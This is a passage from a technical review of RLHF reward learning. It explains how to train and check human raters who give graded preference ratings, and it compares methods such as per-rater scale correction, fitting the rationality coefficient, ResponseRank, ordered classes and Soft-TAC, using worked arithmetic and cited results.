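|---|---|
| Worked pairs with the correct rating explained | worked examples for plain labels |
| Practice ratings with feedback on size | feedback on direction only |
| A qualifying test on new pairs | removal of inaccurate plain labels |
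| Checks for drift during the real work | repeated plain choices |

The worked pairs should include the arithmetic. For the two vans in the earlier example, the best possible final scores are 45 and 40, so the rating is +5 on a slider where one point stands for one dollar. Another pair could show a difference twice as large. Worked examples seem to help with simpler labels. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a test on 300 segments of a driving task that experts had labelled. Crowd workers who studied five worked examples agreed with the experts more often than workers who read only the task description. Agreement reached 98% after a filter removed labels from workers who did badly on a set of expert-checked examples. The increase from filtering came from excluding those workers' labels, so it doesn't show that anyone learned.

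Feedback after each practice rating should give the true difference as well as which side was better. If someone rates a difference of 2 as +6 and a difference of 8 as +8, telling them only that they chose the better side both times would not correct their exaggeration of the smaller difference. The practice clips should also show the agent's real level of skill, since a set full of accidents could make raters more cautious, as the crash video did in the study by Dandekar and colleagues.

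The qualifying test needs more than a few pairs. In the second experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, scores on the last six practice pairs did not predict how well people followed regret afterwards (a rank correlation of −0.14 among ten people). In the partial-return group, everyone had the same practice score, so the test couldn't separate them. For graded ratings, suppose a rater has noise of 3.5 points and sees the eight differences used earlier, from −8 to +8, three times each in different pairs. Those 24 ratings would estimate the slope to within about 0.3, enough to detect a rater who halves every difference. The pass mark should depend on whether raters get the direction and order of the differences right, because a project can correct a regular distortion later.

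During the real work, repeating one pair after every ten, with the sides swapped, would show whether a rater's scale is shrinking or stretching. A single repeat is too noisy to show much, because if each rating has noise of 3.5 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 5. Averaging over ten repeats reduces the standard error to 1.6, so a shift of three or four points would be noticeable. A few pairs from the practice game could also check whether the rater still reports known differences correctly. If the rater fails a check, the message should suggest a break without giving the right answer, as in FARPLS, because correcting the rater would change the scale partway through the dataset.

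Practice also takes time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid raters $15 an hour, and their payments suggest that a session took about 30 minutes with a lesson and about 15 without one.

### Does training replace the rater's judgment?

If people learn to answer as a formula predicts, the formula will fit their answers better even if it doesn't describe what they want, and a designer could wrongly conclude that it does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person uses their underlying reward function to form a preference, not the function itself. For example, someone who thinks hitting a sheep is terrible still thinks so after learning to count only what happens inside a segment.

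Their experiments can't test this reply, because participants used rewards that the researchers had taught them. The survey afterwards also gives some support to the objection. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Both groups still followed their rule in about three quarters of their choices, so people will evidently apply a standard that they only partly accept.

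The reply also assumes that people already have a settled reward function that a lesson or a new question can leave unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation. If so, the lesson or question may help create the preference it is supposed to reveal. But the same argument applies to ordinary labelling. "Which path do you prefer?" is also a cue, and its vagueness lets raters choose different standards without reporting them.

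The seriousness of the objection depends on the raters' purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes projects in which annotators extend the designers' judgment. OpenAI's researchers, for example, wrote that they were aligning their InstructGPT model to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about difficult cases and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when hiring. Training raters to apply a standard fits that purpose, but it is much harder to justify when a project claims to be learning what the public wants.

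In that case, practice should use an artificial game to teach people how to report a difference, and leave them to decide what matters in the real task. Researchers could check this by having people rate some real pairs by their own taste before and after practice, while a control group rates them twice without practising. The most useful pairs would be those whose two segments start in the same state, end in the same state and involve no chance, because learning to use partial return instead of regret, or the reverse, shouldn't change those ratings. If the trained group begins to prefer different segments and the control group doesn't, the practice has changed more than how people report their preferences.

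## Learning a reward from imperfectly calibrated ratings

Some raters will stay miscalibrated however much they practise, so a project needs a way to learn from ratings it can't fully trust. Training methods differ in how much of each number they use. The one that uses the most corrects each rater's scale and treats the result as a difference in return. Others keep only the order of a person's ratings or only their direction, and a project can always use plain choices instead. Using less of the number protects against more kinds of error but loses information about the size of the difference.

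### Correcting each rater's scale

To correct a rater's scale, researchers need that person's ratings of pairs whose true differences in return are already known. Each rater learns the rewards of an artificial game and rates pairs from it, and the researchers fit a curve relating the true differences to that person's ratings. They then invert the curve to convert later ratings into return differences, and check the result on pairs they left out of the fit.

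Rater B, from the earlier comparison of four raters, gave ratings of 5, 8, 10 and 10 to true differences in return of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Inverting B's curve converts a rating of +5 to a difference of 1 and a rating of +8 to a difference of 2. Interpolating between them converts a +7 to about 1.7. If B gave that +7 to a held-out pair with a true difference of 1.5, the correction would reduce the error from 5.5 points to about 0.2.

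The correction fails at the top of the slider. B answered +10 to differences of both 4 and 8, so no curve can recover which one a new +10 represents. The best single guess is their average, 6, but that number depends on which pairs the researchers included. If the real task contained an accident worth 50 points, B would answer +10 again and the program would record a 6. Even without noise, a +10 from B shows only that the difference is more than 2.

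The program can avoid this false precision by leaving the rating as it is and putting its own estimate of the difference, d, through B's curve f. The loss is then

(r − f(d))²

When B answers +10, this loss is zero whether d is 4, 8 or 50, so the rating only sets a minimum for d. The formula also gives less weight to ratings from the flat part of the curve, where a small error in placing the marker causes a larger error in the estimated difference in return. One point on B's slider corresponds to about 0.2 points of return near zero, but to 1 point between +8 and +10.

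Researchers can also measure a large difference in steps. To estimate a difference of 8, they could ask B about four differences of 2 and add the corrected answers. If each answer is off by about 1 point, independently of the others, the total will be off by about 2. This works only if segments of intermediate quality exist, and there may be none when a single event, such as hitting a pedestrian, causes the whole difference.

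Nobody seems to have tried this correction on people's graded preference ratings. The main doubt is whether a curve measured in an artificial game still holds in the real task. If someone scales their ratings to the largest difference they have seen, their curve will change in any task with a different range of differences. Testing the curve on a second game with larger returns would reveal this, while testing it on held-out pairs from the same game would not.

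### Why choices can't reveal β

Choosing between two segments doesn't involve a rating scale that needs correcting, but choices alone can't determine the rationality coefficient, β, because only the product of β and the difference in reward affects how likely a choice is. If a rater picks the better segment 73% of the time, that product is 1. Repeating the question would make the estimate of the product more precise, but it wouldn't separate β from the difference in reward.

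Having several raters judge the same segments does reveal the ratios between their coefficients. If a second person picks the better segment 99.3% of the time, the product for that person is 5, so the second β is five times the first whatever the true difference is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate rewards and relative coefficients together. Its algorithm fixes the unit by giving the rewards an average of zero and a root mean square of one, and it needs no questions with known answers. Someone who clicks at random gets a β near zero, and someone who reliably picks the worse option gets a negative one.

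The sign is ambiguous too, because flipping the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also gives each expert a signed coefficient. Whether its training finds the true ranking or the reverse depends on whether most experts are reliable and on how the program initializes the reward.

For a single rater, the missing unit usually does no harm. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, even if its unit differs. The unit matters more when a program combines choices with another kind of feedback.

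Letting the noise vary between items doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. They resolve the ambiguity by adding two labels to each individual chatbot answer, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 10, and an answer passes the first 84% of the time and the second 16%. If the noise is normally distributed, the answer's average quality and the standard deviation of the noise must both be 5. In their experiments on real datasets, these labels came from scores by other reward models or language-model judges, so the results don't show that people can apply such thresholds consistently.

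### Fitting β with a known reward

A practice game can supply the missing unit. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, people first give feedback under a reward that the researchers know. For comparisons, the program then chooses

β̂ = the β that maximizes Σ [β G(chosen) − log(exp(β G₁) + exp(β G₂))]

where G₁ and G₂ are the known returns of the two segments and the sum runs over the pairs. This is the β that makes the person's choices most probable. A rater who picks the better segment in 73 of 100 pairs that differ by 10 points gets an estimate of about 0.1. A rater who never makes a mistake has no finite estimate, because a larger β always fits better.

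The researchers simulated people giving feedback about routes across coloured tiles. Each simulated person gave five answers under each of four known rewards, then five under an unknown one. A learner that used the fitted β did almost as well as one that had the true β. A learner that assumed a β of 1 did much worse when the simulated person's answers were noisy.

Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks a segment that is 10 points worse. With β set to 0.1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 27%. With β set to 1, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the learner will reject the true reward in favor of one that makes the choice more likely. A β that is too low only slows learning, so the paper recommends erring on that side. When the assumed β was too low, the learned rewards led to equally good routes, but the reward values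 were less accurate, which is a drawback for anyone who needs accurate sizes.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic mistakes, because the learner treated them as noise. The researchers simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is random behaviour, the learner scored 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. Fitting β didn't help when demonstrators were too optimistic about what would happen next.

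Each of the seven people in the user study then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations under each of five rewards. The researchers tested each reward with a β fitted on the other four. Fitting improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), but it made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). The researchers had deliberately made the demonstrations hard, with time pressure and an agent that kept sliding if the person did nothing. The comparisons had little noise to model because people's choices were near-optimal. The paper leaves open how to estimate β without teaching people a reward.

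Even an accurate β wouldn't correct a graded scale. Raters A, B and C always chose the better segment, so their choices would give them the same β although their ratings are very different.

### Lowering β on suspect answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model reads the question and the two answers and estimates D, the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression. The program then calculates

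β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a D of 0.2 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.9 gives 0.02. At the start of training, the suspect answer then has about a fiftieth of the influence of the other one.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, using simulated labels, three out of four of which favoured the biased answer. A language model trained with a fixed β of 1 gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With the varying β, it did so 67.6% of the time. The gain depended on how often the judge detected the bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it detected less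 than 55% of the time.

This approach targets errors that no rescaling can fix. If raters mark a vehicle down whenever it brakes hard, lowering β on those pairs would reduce the resulting error. But someone would first have to decide that disliking hard braking is a bias and not a preference. The questions in these experiments had a least biased answer to aim for, which questions of taste don't have. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

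### Keeping only the order within each rater

If a rater gives larger ratings to larger differences but the exact curve is unknown or unstable, a program can use the order and ignore the numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues designed their ResponseRank method for this situation:

1. Group the comparisons by rater, so that the program never sets one person's +8 against another's.
2. Write each comparison with the preferred item first, and rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
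3. Add an imaginary comparison, called the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking and fix its strength at zero.
4. Train the reward model so that its predicted differences make these rankings as probable as possible.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top. At each place, the chance of picking a comparison is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of the exponentials of everything not yet placed. Suppose B rates three comparisons +10, +8 and +5, and the reward model currently predicts differences of 3, 1 and 2. The probability of B's ranking is

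e³/(e³ + e¹ + e² + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + e² + 1) × e²/(e² + 1) = 0.14

where each 1 comes from the anchor. If the model changed its predictions to 3, 2 and 1, the probability would rise to 0.31 and the loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.16. The anchor preserves the direction of each preference, because predicting a negative difference would put that comparison below zero and make the ranking less likely. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

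B's exaggeration of small differences does no harm here, because B and the perfectly calibrated rater A put these comparisons in the same order. Saturation still loses information, because the program has to place B's tied +10 ratings in separate rankings and so gets no direct information about which difference is larger.

If the comparisons are varied enough, ranking a rater's preferences by strength can show the relative sizes of the differences in return, even if no single rating is accurate. For example, if a rater's preference for one parcel over none is stronger than their preference for avoiding nine potholes but weaker than for avoiding eleven, then a parcel is worth about as much as avoiding ten potholes.

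Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method in simulations, using response times as the sign of strength, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. They divided 50 comparisons into five groups and in some runs gave each group its own speed. One competing method used regression with the correct curve linking time to strength, but without the differences in speed. The table shows the Pearson Distance Correlation, the measure of learned sizes described earlier, averaged over 100 runs with noisy choices and times:

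| Method | Groups share one scale | Groups have different scales |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Regression with the correct curve | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| ResponseRank | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ResponseRank with everyone in one group | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled strengths | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Regression on preference strengths worked slightly better than ranking them when all raters used the same scale, but much worse than ignoring strength when their scales differed. This is a strong reason to fit a separate curve for each rater. ResponseRank's advantage also depends on how informative the strengths are. When the researchers simulated response times with a more realistic psychological model, which made them noisier, ResponseRank scored 0.56 with different scales, compared with 0.50 for learning from choices alone.

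The method's test on human data used MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. Kaufmann and colleagues sampled one person's choice for each pair and trained reward models with several signs of strength. They averaged the scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, over 30 runs:

| Sign of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (plain choices) | 52.6 |
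| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random | 47.7 |

Agreement raised the score by 3.0 points. Stated strength raised it by 0.6, which could be due to chance (p = 0.414). Response time did no better than random numbers, possibly because the recorded time included other work, such as writing a justification.

The comparison behind these results put graded ratings at a disadvantage. Annotators could state only a "slight" or a "clear" preference, so most rankings based on these ratings held two comparisons, and a third of the comparisons had no partner. The agreement rankings held 4.6 comparisons on average, and shorter versions of them gave smaller gains. The agreement score also counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, so part of its success may come from stated strength. It also needed four people's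 answers for every pair. A slider with 21 positions would allow much longer rankings for each person, but nobody seems to have tested the method on one.

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained agents in three simulated robot tasks and a driving task. They took the strength of each preference from the difference in simulated return, so no human ratings were involved. ResponseRank generally produced better reward models and agents than training on choices alone, but with five runs per task, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

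### Ordered classes

When people rate single clips, a program can treat the ratings as ordered classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". In the method proposed by Kharyal and colleagues, the program takes one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted return. The loss is the average squared gap between each clip's predicted rank and its class. Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The gaps are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is 0.67. The program uses a smoothed version of the ranks because ordinary ranks jump when two returns swap places, which gives the training algorithm no useful gradient.

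An earlier rating method needs a boundary between each pair of classes and pulls every clip's return towards the middle of its class. Kharyal and colleagues' method does neither. They prove that if the ratings contain no mistakes and the reward model can represent the true reward, their loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that put the classes in the right order. The ratings therefore don't determine how far apart the returns are. In the earlier Hopper example, the four behaviours had returns of 20, 100, 250 and 700, and a reward that gave them returns of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have the same minimum loss as the true reward.

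The proof's assumption of noise-free ratings is strong, because a single clip in the wrong class can rule out the true reward. Nevertheless, with ratings calculated from the simulator's return, agents trained with the loss reached higher final returns than those trained with four competing methods in four of six tasks. In the study of eight people described earlier, agents trained with the loss on human ratings also did better than those trained with the older rating method on both tasks (p < 0.006). The same loss could probably handle graded comparisons if the program ranked predicted differences in return instead of the returns themselves, but this would be a new method that needs testing.

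### Directions only

Muslimani and colleagues use only the direction of each preference. They start from the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which without ties is the share of pairs on which a reward function agrees with a person minus the share on which it disagrees. Because this score changes in jumps, they replace it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, and train the reward model to minimize

1 − average of tanh(α d)

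where d is the predicted return of the preferred segment minus that of the other one, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens.

Soft-TAC and cross-entropy behave differently when the model's prediction strongly contradicts a label. Suppose α is 1 and the model predicts that the preferred segment is 4 points worse. Cross-entropy then pushes d upwards with a strength of 0.98, while Soft-TAC pushes with a strength of about 0.001. Labels that look like gross mistakes therefore have almost no effect under Soft-TAC, but if the model starts out badly wrong, correct labels may have little effect too.

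As α grows, the best reward under Soft-TAC is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, as long as each pair has less than a 50% chance of being labeled wrongly. Muslimani and colleagues prove this using an earlier theorem about noisy labels. The condition allows for occasional mistakes on close pairs, but not for a bias that most raters share. If most raters prefer the worse of two drives because the better one includes hard braking, the chance of a wrong label on that pair is above 50%.

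So far, human choices show no clear advantage for Soft-TAC:

- In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC was the fitting method behind the 70% landing rate reported earlier, and cross-entropy was the one behind the 50% rate (p = 0.29).
- In Reacher, using the single-clip ratings collected by Kharyal and colleagues and converted into pairs, average returns were −23.3 and −30.6 (p = 0.055).
- In Hopper, using the same kind of data, they were 1,011 and 991 (p = 0.40).

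The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with labels derived from lap times. Agents trained with Soft-TAC had an average fastest lap of 271 seconds, compared with 278 for cross-entropy. Both methods learned only the reward for progress along the track. It reached 7.0 with Soft-TAC but stopped at 0.5 with cross-entropy, because pairs that the model couldn't fit offset the effect of the others. The faster laps show that 7.0 worked better than 0.5, but not that 7.0 is the right size, since the labels recorded only which lap was faster.

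### When to discard the sizes

Plain choices are the safest option when a person's ratings contain no information about size. Using them discards no information from Rater C, who answers +5 or −5 to everything, and it improves the reward model when a rater's sizes are random. In the simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, shuffling the strengths cut the reward model's accuracy on new choices to 67%, compared with 77% for plain choices. Random strengths also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.9 points.

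If some raters' sizes are useless, a project can still use everyone else's. In ResponseRank, the program can put each of rater C's comparisons in its own group, so that it uses only which option C chose, while still ranking the other raters' comparisons.

### From a rater's profile to a method

To choose a method for each rater, researchers can first check whether the ratings favor the option with the higher return in pairs with large known differences. They can then check whether larger differences get larger ratings, and finally whether the same curve fits a second game with a different range of returns. Each check a rater passes justifies using more of the information in their ratings. Researchers should also look for errors that correlate with a visible feature, because a rater can pass all three checks and still be biased on certain pairs.

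| What the checks show | What to do | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| direction is often wrong even on large differences | retrain the rater or leave the ratings out | removing inaccurate labels improved plain choices |
| direction is right but the sizes carry no information | use plain choices, or Soft-TAC if gross mistakes are likely | plain choices have trained many agents; Soft-TAC showed no significant gain |
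| sizes are in the right order but the curve is unstable | rank each rater's comparisons with ResponseRank | no significant gain from two levels of stated strength |
| the same curve fits both games | correct each rater's scale and treat ratings at the end of the slider as minimums | none |
| errors follow a visible feature | change the instructions, or lower β on the affected pairs | none for lowering β, which Horter and colleagues tested on simulated labels |

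With so little human evidence, a project should test its choice of method before relying on it. This is easy in the practice game because the researchers know its reward. They can train one reward model on the practice ratings with the proposed method and another on the same ratings reduced to plain choices, then compare both models' predictions with the true differences in return on held-out pairs. If the first model is no more accurate, the project should use the plain choices.
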